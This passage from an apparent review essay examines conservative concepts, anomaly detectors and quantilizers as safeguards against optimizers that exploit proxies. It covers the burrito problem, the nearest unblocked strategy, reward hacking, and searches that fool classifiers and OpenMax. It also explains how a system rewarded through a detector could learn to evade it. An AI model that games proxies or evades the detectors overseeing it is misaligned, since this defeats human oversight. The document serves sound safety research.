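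The last column gives a statistical reason to prefer narrow rules. If the positive examples are random draws from the category, a rule that accepts |h| numbers gives any particular series of n examples a probability of (1/|h|)ⁿ. *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, an online tutorial, explains that a smaller rule's advantage therefore grows exponentially with the number of examples. Four examples favor the primes over the nine odd numbers by a factor of 2.7, and eight would favor them by 7.5. But the same formula favors the list of four over every other rule, so only a preference for simple rules keeps the learner from choosing it.

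### The burrito problem

In Arbital's main example, an AI sees five burritos and five other things, then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. A learner designed to find the simplest rule that fits its examples would leave out "not poisonous" unless one of the negative examples is a poisoned burrito. If the designers include one with botulinum toxin, the rule may still allow ricin, and if they include ricin as well, it may still allow radioactive iodine.

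A narrow rule draws a boundary closely around the positive examples. If those are five ordinary burritos, none containing poison, then a poisoned burrito should fall outside the boundary, and the designers never have to name a poison. The boundary still needs room for a sixth ordinary burrito that isn't molecularly identical to the five.

*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) proves this reasoning correct in one setting. A school publishes an admission rule, and rejected applicants then change themselves to satisfy it. An error is counted if an applicant can reach even one point that the rule accepts but should have rejected. This harsh standard is much like facing a search that exploits any mistake within its reach.

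The smallest rule that fits all the examples works here, where "smallest" means that it lies inside every other candidate rule that fits them. If the true rule is among the candidates, it fits the examples too, so the smallest rule lies inside it and accepts nothing bad. For screwdrivers described by handle and blade length, with upright rectangles as the candidate rules, the smallest rule is the tightest rectangle around the good examples.

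A least rule doesn't always exist. The odd numbers from 3 to 19 that contain no digit 7 also fit the number example. This rule accepts 9 and 15, which aren't prime, but rejects the primes 7 and 17. If these were the only two candidates, neither would be a safe choice. Sharma and Sun prove that a class of rules is learnable under every pattern of movement only if it isn't too flexible (it has finite VC dimension) and a least rule exists for every consistent set of examples with at least one negative. The more demanding assumption is that the true rule is among the candidates. It fails, for example, if the true rule excludes brittle alloys but every candidate is a rectangle of handle and blade lengths.

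Jessica Taylor, the agenda's lead author, is skeptical of the statistical version for physical objects. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, she considers searching for a simple set of good burritos and treating the examples as uniform draws from it. The method makes a strong assumption about where the examples came from. It also favors burritos whose atoms can be arranged in few ways, because including them adds less to the size of the set.

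### Causes and images

Two burritos can look identical on camera even if only one is poisonous. Arbital therefore argues that the boundary has to enclose what the AI models as the causes of its sense data, rather than the images themselves.

Taylor and colleagues describe a system that has to put food in a room and learns whether it succeeded from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button. Together, a printed photograph of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a person tricked into pressing the button would produce the same readings as a real sandwich. Adding sensors makes the deception harder, but they doubt this will keep working as systems become more capable.

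Taylor and colleagues' alternative starts from a state G in which the room certainly contains a sandwich. A function φ reduces each state S of the AI's world model to a short list of features, and the system scores S by −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖². This is a distance-based detector applied to states of the world. If designers choose φ for its ability to predict later observations, the photograph should end up far from the sandwich, since moving the camera would reveal the paper. The method can still fail if the system replaces its sensor feeds with a simulation, because every later observation would then match. They suggest also using the events that led up to a state, but say the idea needs more work.

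A comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* relays a small real case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. A robot learned to recognize success at a task, apparently putting a block into a slot, and then had to reproduce it. The robot held the block where it looked slotted in the camera images, though it was far from the slot. Giving the robot its joint positions seems to have fixed the problem. A detector that used only the camera images would also have missed the error.

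### Conservative planning and flagged steps

A dangerous process could still produce an ordinary burrito. Conservative planning applies the same preference to methods, so the AI would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building nanomachines to assemble the burrito. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI in a video game watches human players run around and then has to move a box across a room. The AI can fly, but if it planned conservatively it would stay on the ground.

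A rule about the product can't replace a rule about the method. A commenter on Taylor's post points out that cloning an example burrito exactly would require nanotechnology, so the narrowest rule about the product could require the strangest way of making it. Forbidding nanotechnology by name is not much better, because designers would have to define it and would overlook similar techniques.

Arbital describes two ways to use the idea. The planner can look for a plan with few or no unusual steps, or it can produce the plan that is best on other grounds and flag the unusual steps for a person to check. Flagging makes sense when the unusual method has advantages, for instance if nanomachines would cause the fewest side effects. It also lets the person concentrate on a few steps. Suppose an AI tasked with painting cars pink finds a loophole in its other safeguards and plans to turn all the matter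 it can reach into pink cars. Flagging would at least prevent a step such as taking stars apart from going ahead automatically.

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) recommends a similar order of preference. A system should use solutions that people have already used and approved, or ones that it is confident, with good reason, are permissible. If it has neither, it should ask for help or choose an option that is permissible on any reasonable reading, which may mean doing nothing.

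In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Steven Byrnes proposes a way to make a planner cautious. The planner predicts a reward for each familiar piece of a new plan and then combines the predictions. If three pieces score 9, 8 and −5, the average is 4 and the plan looks good. Taking the minimum instead gives −5, so one bad piece is enough to reject the plan. The system could also pause and let a person decide between the conflicting considerations. Byrnes admits that the threshold is a problem, because too much caution stops the system from doing anything and too little makes it miss important conflicts.

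The strongest formal result for this view is in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealized agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a fixed threshold, say 95%, and picks the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new recipe has expected rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 under them, and a familiar recipe has 0.6 under all three. The new recipe is better on average (0.82 against 0.6), but its worst case is 0.1, so the agent makes the familiar one.

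The agent sometimes hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person, but does so less often over time. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any event in a broad class the designers fix in advance, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to specify which events they fear, as the burrito problem requires. In the long run the agent also does at least as well as its mentor. However, the calculations are intractable in general.

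### Preventing extreme and unforeseen solutions

According to Arbital, conservatism might help with three related failures. An optimizer may choose an extreme case that technically satisfies the goal, it may find a high-scoring option that nobody imagined, or it may behave well until new options become available and then switch to them. Favoring options close to accepted examples would count against the strange option in each case.

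The recommender example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which utility fell from 20 to 14.1, shows how much flagging could help. Suppose all four attributes lie between 4 and 6 in the human examples, and a detector rejects anything outside that range. The optimizer can then push the two attributes missing from the proxy, content diversity and community well-being, down only to 4 instead of zero. Revenue and engagement quality rise to about 5.8 each, and utility is about 19.7. If the examples ranged from 1 to 9, utility would be 16, so the benefit depends on how narrow the accepted range is.

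The detector in this example has to measure diversity and well-being, but it doesn't need to know whether people want more or less of them. That is an advantage over repairing the proxy, which requires knowing how much people value each attribute.

Familiar results can still be bad. Arbital describes an AI that learns its goal from smiling faces. The simplest concept might lead it to fill the world with microscopic smiley faces, while a conservative one would require smiles on actual people. But a conservative planner might produce those smiles with an existing drug such as heroin. Arbital therefore presents conservatism as one component of a safe system, with the caution that a powerful search might find loopholes in conservatism.

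### Why ordinary training falls short

Taylor and colleagues ask for a concept of "screwdriver" that is neither the simplest nor the smallest, and explain why three existing methods would probably not produce one.

The obvious method is to train a classifier on positive and negative examples and make the object it rates highest. To work well, it needs negative examples of the edge cases that the search will find, but the training set contains few of them. Designers can add some, but people may struggle to label such odd objects correctly, and neural networks trained this way still have other edge cases. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, has the same weakness because by default it also learns a simple separation between good and bad.

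In generative adversarial training, one network learns to make objects and another learns to distinguish them from real examples. This pushes the first network toward making typical objects, but the test may be too strict. If the real examples are screwdrivers and the first network can't obtain the exact shades of paint used on them, the second can always identify its copies, however good they are.

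Taylor and colleagues think that good anomaly detection would usefully extend many of these methods. They suggest reducing the examples to their important features, generating new objects that match those features, and then using anomaly detection to catch the odd ones. They also suggest accepting only items that are unambiguously positive. But they are not sure whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, meaning a category with a real unity, or whether the term is only a label for various intuitions about caution.

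Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubts that designers need to work on conservatism separately. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano (2016) supposes there is a judge, a procedure that can identify a good burrito given enough time. An AI rewarded by this judge could learn the concept "definitely a burrito" by itself and stick to it, because doing so reliably earns reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that generalizing cautiously from sample burritos seems much easier than building a judge that can detect poisons its builders don't know about. Christiano answered that the judge might need to check only 1% of the burritos, so it could use 50 times the producer's resources. But Christiano also said that the biggest open problem for this approach is finding a way for the judge to win.

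So the disagreement is largely about whether a good judge is available. Conservative concepts look most useful where people can recognize typical good items but can't reliably evaluate strange ones. Even there, Christiano sees little hope that an AI will generalize as intended without a judge.

### Attempts to make the idea precise

Alex Turner's *Open-Category Classification* turns the burrito problem into a training objective. The objective penalizes errors, complexity, and the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to known classes, so most of the space should end up as "unknown". The last penalty resembles the open space risk of Scheirer and colleagues. The classifier may at first label a few outlying examples "unknown" to keep the known region small, then expand the region as similar examples accumulate.

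That share is hard to measure for a neural network, though it can be counted directly for a decision tree. If a tree classifies a single gray pixel with 256 possible values and accepts the values below 64, it accepts a quarter of the space. For neural networks, Turner prefers an approximation that compresses images to fewer dimensions and searches outward for the edge of each accepted region. The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Turner proposes a trial on a space small enough to count completely, but the post reports no results.

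*Conservative classifiers* (Taylor, 2016) gives a rule for deciding when to trust a judgment. Let p_train(x) be the probability of item x among the training data and p_test(x) its predicted probability in use. The system relies on its classifier with probability

π(x) = min{1, d · p_train(x) / p_test(x)}

and otherwise stops, for example to ask a person. If relying on the classifier has an expected cost of at most 1 on training data, then it adds an expected cost of at most d in use, because p_test(x)π(x) never exceeds d · p_train(x). With d = 2, a design that makes up 0.1% of the training data but 10% of the optimizer's output would get through only 2% of the time. The rule therefore responds to the optimizer's preference for an item, not just to the item's rarity. It requires good estimates of both probabilities, and Taylor notes that something as trivial as a timestamp would make every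 new item look unlike the training data.

No one appears to have built a full conservative concept learner, a system that learns a simple, narrow boundary around causes in the world and plans within it. The AI Alignment Forum's *Conservatism (AI)* page is still a stub that lists a few proposals and theoretical results. The closest working systems are one-class detectors.

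## The objection that a search finds what the detector wrongly accepts

If designers rely on a conservative concept to keep a powerful search safe, the concept itself must not fail. The Arbital page that introduces the idea also raises this problem. A strong search looks for the accepted item that does best on some other criterion, and even a narrow boundary may contain a few dangerous items. A burrito concept might exclude every common poison and still accept one harmful recipe, which could also be the cheapest. Conservatism may still turn out to be simple enough to have no loopholes.

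One of the two repairs Arbital suggests is to flag unusual steps for a person to check. This has the usual problems of human checking, and it doesn't help with a dangerous item inside the boundary, because the detector doesn't flag it.

The other repair widens the definition of "unusual". Suppose the search is for cheap burritos, and only one acceptable burrito costs less than a cent. The AI would treat that burrito as an exception because it is the only acceptable one with the property the search selects for. But anything an AI plans is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it, so the rule might flag everything.

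### The selection argument

For example, a detector might wrongly accept 1 in 10,000 bad candidates, with each error independent of the others.

| Bad candidates checked | Expected number accepted | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | almost 100% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, and only the amount of searching changes.

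An accepted bad design does no harm unless the search returns it, so the argument also assumes that bad designs score well. If the best good design scores 90 and no bad design scores above 80, the search never returns a bad one. But if the proxy overrates some bad designs, as in reward hacking, one of the 100 accepted bad designs may have the highest score overall.

The chance of accepting at least one bad candidate also depends on whether the detector's errors are independent. Suppose the million candidates are really 1,000 designs, each in 1,000 nearly identical versions, and the detector treats all versions of a design alike. The expected number accepted is still 100, but the chance of accepting any falls to about 10%. Errors can also depend on the score, in ways the average error rate doesn't show. The detector may catch nearly all of the highest-scoring bad designs if they are also the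 most extreme, but few if they score well because they resemble good designs.

The table also assumes that the detector checks every candidate. In a blind search, the detector checks only the winner, so a bad winner gets through 1 time in 10,000 no matter how many candidates the search examined. If an operator reruns the search after each rejection, the risk rises, but only to 0.1% after ten bad winners.

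These figures overstate the detector's reliability. On the ImageNet benchmark described earlier, SCALE accepted 17% of far outliers. At that rate, a detector has an 84% chance of accepting at least one of ten bad winners.

### Selecting for errors

In a related effect that statisticians call the winner's curse, or the optimizer's curse, the option that looks best tends to be one whose value was overestimated. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that an acceptance rule can make this worse. For example, a change might make a system worse by an amount e, and the measurement of its effect might have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of e. Although the measurement is right on average, a rule that accepts only changes with a positive measured effect will accept this one 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53e on average,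 so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about 0.53e.

How quickly the problem grows with more searching depends on how common very large errors are. If errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of a million is about 4.9. Searching 10,000 times as many candidates doesn't even double it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) accordingly finds only a weak form of Goodhart's law in this case. (Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people optimize the measure.)

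If errors instead follow a power law, under which enormous errors are rare but not negligible, pushing the measure higher can make the true result worse. Even a measure that has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal may then do harm if people use it to select fewer than the top 14% of candidates. An operator will often not know whether errors follow a power law, because an ordinary test set contains few of the rare, large errors.

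Large errors are also more likely where data are sparse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model of treatment outcomes passes the usual checks. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated, its data come from random assignment, and the analysts split their sample. Yet the treatment it rates highest provides none of the predicted benefit. The example is stylized, but the failure occurs without an attacker, as in the search for DNA sequences described earlier.

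### Patching one loophole at a time

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why forbidding a bad result may not be enough. In its example, programmers tell an AI to make people happy and find that it plans to give them heroin. They forbid heroin, and the plan changes to cocaine. They forbid all known drugs, and it changes to researching a new one. If the AI may not administer any drug, it can pay people to do so. Each time, the search returns something close to the forbidden plan, because whatever made that plan score well usually makes similar plans score well too.

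According to Arbital, the problem arises when a search selects plans for their results, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the relevant alternatives, and the AI has no complete definition of what people want. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because programmers who forbid the center square can check that no other square is almost the center. Chess is too complicated for such a check, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep correcting its criteria for good play.

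Arbital concludes that an AI should work within conservative categories of approved plans, rather than being free to do anything not yet forbidden. So the argument initially supports drawing a boundary around positive examples. It becomes an objection when designers have to repair that boundary by adding examples of what it wrongly accepted.

In a comment on the article, Christiano says that maximizing a goal with improvised penalties for bad solutions looks doomed, and he expects sensible designers to avoid such systems. Yudkowsky suspects that advanced systems will end up maximizing something over a rich space anyway. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* raises the more hopeful possibility that an AI could infer the remaining patches from enough examples, but leaves open whether this can work. A commenter there mentions Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for devising strategies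 in a naval wargame. Several times, a rule change blocked one of Eurisko's strategies and the program found another close to it.

### Images evolved to win confident labels

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tested both the search and the patching on two image classifiers. One recognized handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the other, AlexNet, recognized the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Both networks are now old and small, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

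For each class, an evolutionary algorithm kept the image that had received the highest confidence from the network so far. It repeatedly picked one of these images, changed it at random, and ran the result through the network. If the new image received higher confidence for any class than that class's current best, it replaced that image. In some runs the algorithm altered pixels individually, which produced something like television static. In others it altered a set of mathematical functions that generated the image, which produced patterns with symmetry and repetition. People had already used the second method to breed recognizable pictures, and Nguyen and colleagues hoped the algorithm would produce them too.

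Most of the results were unrecognizable, but the networks were often very confident about them.

| Network | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | static | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | patterned | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | static | 20,000 | 22% |
| ImageNet | patterned | 5,000 | 88% |

The ImageNet network's median confidence in the patterned images was about the same as for real photographs, so a detector based on confidence could hardly have separated the two. Even for the images that looked like static, the network reached at least 99% confidence in 45 of the 1,000 classes. Many patterned images had a few distinguishing features of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball, but not the rest of the object.

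Nguyen and colleagues then put the evolved images into an extra "fooling images" class, trained a new network, and ran the evolution again. For MNIST they repeated this through 15 networks. By the end the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still found images that fooled the newest network.

On ImageNet, retraining with 9,000 evolved images did help, lowering median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. When they tested the retrained network on 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of image generator, it assigned 45 to the extra class. The network had apparently learned the generator's style, which would be less useful against a search that makes its images another way.

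Nguyen and colleagues' explanation resembles the open space problem described earlier. A classifier estimates only the probability of each label given an image, p(y|x), even for images far from any photograph. A model that also estimated the probability of the image itself, p(x), might assign the evolved images a low p(x). Nguyen and colleagues couldn't test this on ImageNet because the generative models of the time didn't scale to images that large.

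### OpenMax under optimization

OpenMax, which compares an image's whole pattern of class scores with the typical pattern for its class, seemed well suited to this problem. Bendale and Boult tested it on 15,000 of the evolved images, 15,000 photographs from unknown classes and 50,000 from known ones. It handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a confidence threshold did, and was especially good at rejecting the evolved images.

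Bendale and Boult explain that evolution had raised the score of one class without adjusting the scores of related classes. To get past OpenMax, an image would also need the right relative scores for the 999 other classes. They hoped that any image meeting all these constraints would also look right to people.

But the evolutionary search had run against a network without OpenMax, so it did not take the detector into account. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, ran searches directly against OpenMax, which Boult had helped invent. They started from 12 images: eight photographs that the network classified correctly, two patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved, and two images of random noise. OpenMax rejected the patterned and noise images as unknown. The search then made small changes to each image to get the network to assign it to each of the other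 classes in turn. An attempt counted as a failure if it had not succeeded after 500 steps.

Rozsa and colleagues ran two versions of the search. One aimed only at a high score for the chosen class, and the other aimed at the typical pattern of scores that OpenMax uses for that class. The table gives the range of success rates across the starting images.

| Starting images | Ordinary softmax, aimed at the class | OpenMax, aimed at the class | OpenMax, aimed at its typical patterns |
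|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.3–100% | 64.5–91.0% | 97.2–100% |
| Patterned | 99.6–99.9% | 72.9–81.8% | 94.7–98.2% |
| Noise | 99.0–99.9% | 75.3–79.3% | 95.1–95.6% |

OpenMax made the search harder as long as the search ignored what OpenMax measures. Once the search took that into account, OpenMax was about as vulnerable as the ordinary network. The changes to the images were barely visible, so noise images still looked like noise when OpenMax accepted them as goldfish. This contradicts Bendale and Boult's hope, at least for the network and version of OpenMax in the test. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) points out that OpenMax was never aimed directly at adversarial inputs, although it can reject fooling images.

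### Why confidence can grow far from the data

A detector can also fail just because an item is extreme, without any search for the detector's mistakes, as with the one-feature classifier described earlier. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a common type of classifier. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

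Start at the origin and move outward in a straight line. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k at distance α is

zₖ = sₖα + aₖ,

where sₖ is its slope in that direction and aₖ is a constant. The class with the steepest slope pulls further ahead as α grows, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

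The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical weights in the outer regions. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only increases the distance at which the network becomes confident.

This growing confidence is a property of the ReLU architecture, not of classifiers in general. A radial basis function network computes each logit from the new item's similarity to the training examples, using the same Gaussian kernel as the one-class support vector machine. Far from all the examples, the similarities and logits approach zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

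The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image can't move outward forever. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident in a label. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images on each of four datasets still received more than 95% confidence. Designs outside computer vision may have no such limits. If an optimizer pushes a neglected variable to an extreme value, as Russell described, that change alone may raise the classifier's confidence.

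Retraining had much the same effect as in the earlier experiment with evolved images. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to spread its probability evenly on noise images. It then separated new noise from normal images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But when a search adjusted the noise slightly to raise the network's confidence, AUROC fell to 0.03. Training on noise that a search had adjusted raised it to 0.999 without making the classifier less accurate. Neither kind of training helped with photographs from CIFAR-100, where AUROC stayed at about 0.85. Even after training on adjusted noise, scaling up the noise far enough produced confident labels.

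Hein and colleagues also cite evidence that generative models can assign high probability to items from outside their training data. Estimating p(x), as Nguyen and colleagues suggested, may therefore not solve the problem either.

### Detecting altered images is nearly as hard as classifying them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting such inputs and labeling them correctly are closely linked tasks. A detector that is robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that is just as robust to changes of size ε/2.

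Take a photograph of a dog and a detector that is robust up to distance 2. For every altered version within that distance, the detector either outputs "dog" or rejects the image. Now someone changes the photograph by a distance of 1. The new classifier works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts the altered image, use its label, which must be "dog".
2. If the detector rejects it, search for any image within distance 1 of the altered one that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because the original photograph is that close.
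3. Use the label of the image found. It lies within 1 + 1 = 2 of the original photograph, so its label must also be "dog".

For the same reason, a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a robust classifier can be turned into a robust detector at twice the distance.

The result can be used to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector was reported to handle 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly against changes of size 2.9. This implied a classifier that could handle 75% correctly against changes of size 1.45, but the best known classifier handled only 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against a fixed set of altered images, and stronger tests later broke many of them. By contrast, mathematically certified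 results for detectors and classifiers agreed to within two percentage points.

The theorem doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. Its classifier has to search for an accepted image each time the detector rejects one, which may take an impractical amount of computation, so a strong detector might exist without a practical classifier to match. Tramèr doubts that extra computation helps much, because the evidence suggests that robustness is limited mainly by a shortage of data. The proof also requires a true measure of distance, and the usual measure of an adversarial patch's size, the number of adjoining pixels changed, isn't one.

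Tramèr's theorem covers only small changes to normal items and assumes that these changes don't affect the correct label, which is its biggest limit for checking an optimizer. An optimizer may produce a radically new design that is far from every example, or a screwdriver that is close to the good ones but slightly too thin to be safe, so its correct label is different. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust claims that a detector withstands an aimed search, but it doesn't predict how often a detector will miss a strange design.

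### An optimizer is not an attacker

The experiments above mostly used searches that optimized for acceptance by a classifier or detector. An optimizer searching for a cheap screwdriver isn't rewarded for making it look normal, and may have no information about the detector. *Embedded Agency* (2019) separates these situations, listing adversarial Goodhart as a different mechanism from extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. A detector could flag most extremal failures even if it were useless against an attacker.

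The tests of OpenMax partly support this reply. OpenMax rejected many images that had evolved without it, and it blocked between 9% and 35% of attempts that aimed only at a class. But those attempts continued until OpenMax accepted the result or the steps ran out, much as an operator might repeat a blind search until something passes, and most of them succeeded.

A search may fool the detector without access to it if the detector makes the same mistakes as the proxy. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against one network, then tested them on a second network that the search had never used. Some images received at least 99.99% confidence from both networks, while others fooled only the first. The networks shared training data. A proxy and a detector built from the same examples might likewise share errors, which is a reason to build them from different data or features where possible.

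The reply also depends on what the optimizer can learn. Taylor and colleagues consider a safeguard unsatisfactory in the long term if it relies on a system not knowing a fact that it could discover. A detector's existence is such a fact. If designers reward a system only for designs that the detector accepts, getting past the detector becomes part of the system's objective, even if nobody gives it the detector's score.

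## The case for limiting the search instead of inspecting its result

A detector checks an item after the search has already favored it. Designers could instead limit how strongly the search can favor any item. A system under such a limit can produce good results more often than people do, but only by a fixed factor. If people almost never produce a disastrous item, the system will almost never produce one either, and nobody has to be able to recognize a disaster.

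### Bits of unnaturalness

Jessica Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples* puts a number on this limit. Let b(x) be the probability that people would make item x, and d(x) the probability that the new system makes it. The system's bits of unnaturalness are

k = log₂ maxₓ d(x)/b(x),

so no item is more than 2ᵏ times as likely to come from the system as from people. Let c(x) be the harm that item x does, which is never negative. The system's expected harm is then

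E_d[c] = Σₓ d(x)c(x) ≤ Σₓ 2ᵏ b(x)c(x) = 2ᵏ E_b[c].

With k = 10, expected harm is at most 1,024 times the human level. If one human-made screwdriver in a billion is dangerous, at most about one in a million of the system's will be. The designers don't need to know c, so the bound covers dangers that no one has thought of. But the bound is useful only if human-made screwdrivers are rarely dangerous. If one in 1,000 were, a 10-bit limit would guarantee nothing.

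Discarding options also uses up bits. Suppose a factory can make only one in 1,024 of the designs that people come up with. Drawing human designs until one is feasible makes each feasible design 1,024 times as likely, so k = 10. If the only feasible designs were dangerous, this procedure would always return a dangerous one, and k would be very large because people almost never come up with such designs.

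Taylor describes several problems with the measure. Any new way of making something produces items that were unlikely under the old ways, and most of them are harmless, so a strict limit could leave the system making near-copies. Ordinary actions may also have large, unpredictable effects on the distant future, half of them good and half bad. A single bit is enough to rule out the good half, which would leave nothing to offset the harm.

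### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer chooses actions within such a limit. It ranks the actions people might take by their proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by how likely people are to take it. This multiplies the human probability of each action in the top fraction by 1/q and reduces the probability of every other action to zero. The quantilizer therefore has log₂(1/q) bits of unnaturalness, and its expected harm is at most 1/q times the human level. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the bound as 10 times the human level for the top 10% of actions and 100 times for the top 1%.

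If people would stumble on a reward hack once in 10,000 attempts and it has the highest proxy score of all, an ordinary optimizer always chooses it. A quantilizer doesn't detect the hack at any setting of q, but it chooses it only 0.1% of the time with q = 0.1 and 1% of the time with q = 0.01. With q = 0.0001, it chooses the hack every time.

No other method with the same guarantee gets a higher proxy score than a quantilizer. The guarantee fails if a method picks any action more than 1/q times as often as people do, because all the harm might lie in that action. A quantilizer gets the highest score possible under this cap by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows until the total reaches 1.

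Best-of-N sampling has a similar cap. An answer can win only if it is among the N draws, so its probability of winning is at most N times its probability under the language model. Choosing the best of 16 answers therefore adds at most four bits relative to that model.

MIRI adds that a quantilizer may avoid a weakness of systems that accept any result above some standard. Such a system could meet its standard by building a full optimizer. A quantilizer would seldom do this if people seldom do. But its behavior depends on the distribution of human actions it draws from, and choosing that distribution isn't straightforward. A very accurate model of one person in one situation might predict a single action with near certainty, which would leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose between.

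### Limits add up over steps

A limit on each action can become very loose over many actions. For example, suppose a program buys or sells one share every minute in a market where people do either with equal probability. If the program is certain to buy in a given minute, it is only twice as likely to buy as a person, a difference of one bit. Over 20 minutes, the program can produce any chosen pattern of trades with certainty, while a person would produce that pattern about once in a million tries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The bound on expected harm grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of about a million, although no single trade is unusual.

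If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each trade, then the total at most doubles, because the harm from each trade at most doubles. The larger factor applies when the harm depends on the combination of trades. In an extreme case, another computer might record the trades as zeros and ones and later run the record as code, so the trading program could write any software through its trades.

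Designers can avoid this growth in expected harm by applying the limit to whole plans. If a system makes two choices and picks each from the top eighth, expected harm can rise 64-fold, but if it picks the pair from the top eighth of all pairs, harm can rise only 8-fold. Limiting whole plans also weakens the search. A ten-bit limit on a 20-step plan leaves half a bit for each step, so on average the system can make an action only about 1.4 times as likely as people do.

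### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short message?

One objection compares a quantilizer to a full optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. In a long numbered list of plans drawn at random from the human distribution, about one in every 1/q entries belongs to the top fraction q, so it takes about log₂(1/q) bits to write down the number of such a plan. For q = 1/1,000, an optimizer limited to slightly more than ten bits of output could pick a plan that scores as well on the proxy as the quantilizer's.

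The comparison also works in the other direction if the base distribution covers every plan that a computer program can specify and favors short programs. A plan with an n-bit description then has a probability of very roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q of about that size does at least as well as the best n-bit plan. On this view, anyone who doubts that a narrow output channel makes a powerful optimizer safe should also doubt that quantilizing does.

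But the argument equates only their proxy scores, and the harm they might do could still differ. An optimizer that must name an entry on a list of human plans has nearly the same cap as a quantilizer, but one that can output any short program has no such cap unless the base distribution already gives short programs that much probability. People don't act by running random short programs, so the objection seems weak against a quantilizer based on real human behavior. It is stronger against one based on a learned model of people, which may give simple plans more probability than people do.

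### When quantilizing beats imitation

Copying people also keeps a system close to them, so a quantilizer is worth using only if the higher proxy score outweighs the extra risk. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as U + I, where U is the proxy and I is everything it leaves out. The demonstrators don't have to be perfect, but the average of I over their actions must be at least −k. If I is never positive, quantilizing guarantees an average performance of at least

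(average U in the top fraction q) − k/q,

while imitation guarantees the demonstrators' average U minus k. For example, the demonstrators might average 50 on the proxy and their top tenth 70. With k = 1, quantilizing guarantees 60 and imitation 49. With k = 5, quantilizing guarantees only 20 and imitation 45.

The result changes if the proxy can also underrate actions. When I has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization. When I has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. Carey also warns about methods that maximize a weighted sum of proxy score and closeness to the demonstrations, as a penalized search does. If such a method selects a single action from a continuous range, that action had zero probability among the demonstrations, and the possible loss is unlimited.

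Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with recordings of human play. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game with a hidden penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems trained only on the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and quantilizers outperformed them.

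Quantilizers compared less favorably with imitation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Pinball was the only task that satisfied the conditions of the theory. Carey points out that the quantilizers had to learn from a limited sample of human play and only approximated the ideal distribution, which may explain the gap.

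### KL divergence in training language models

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q,

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

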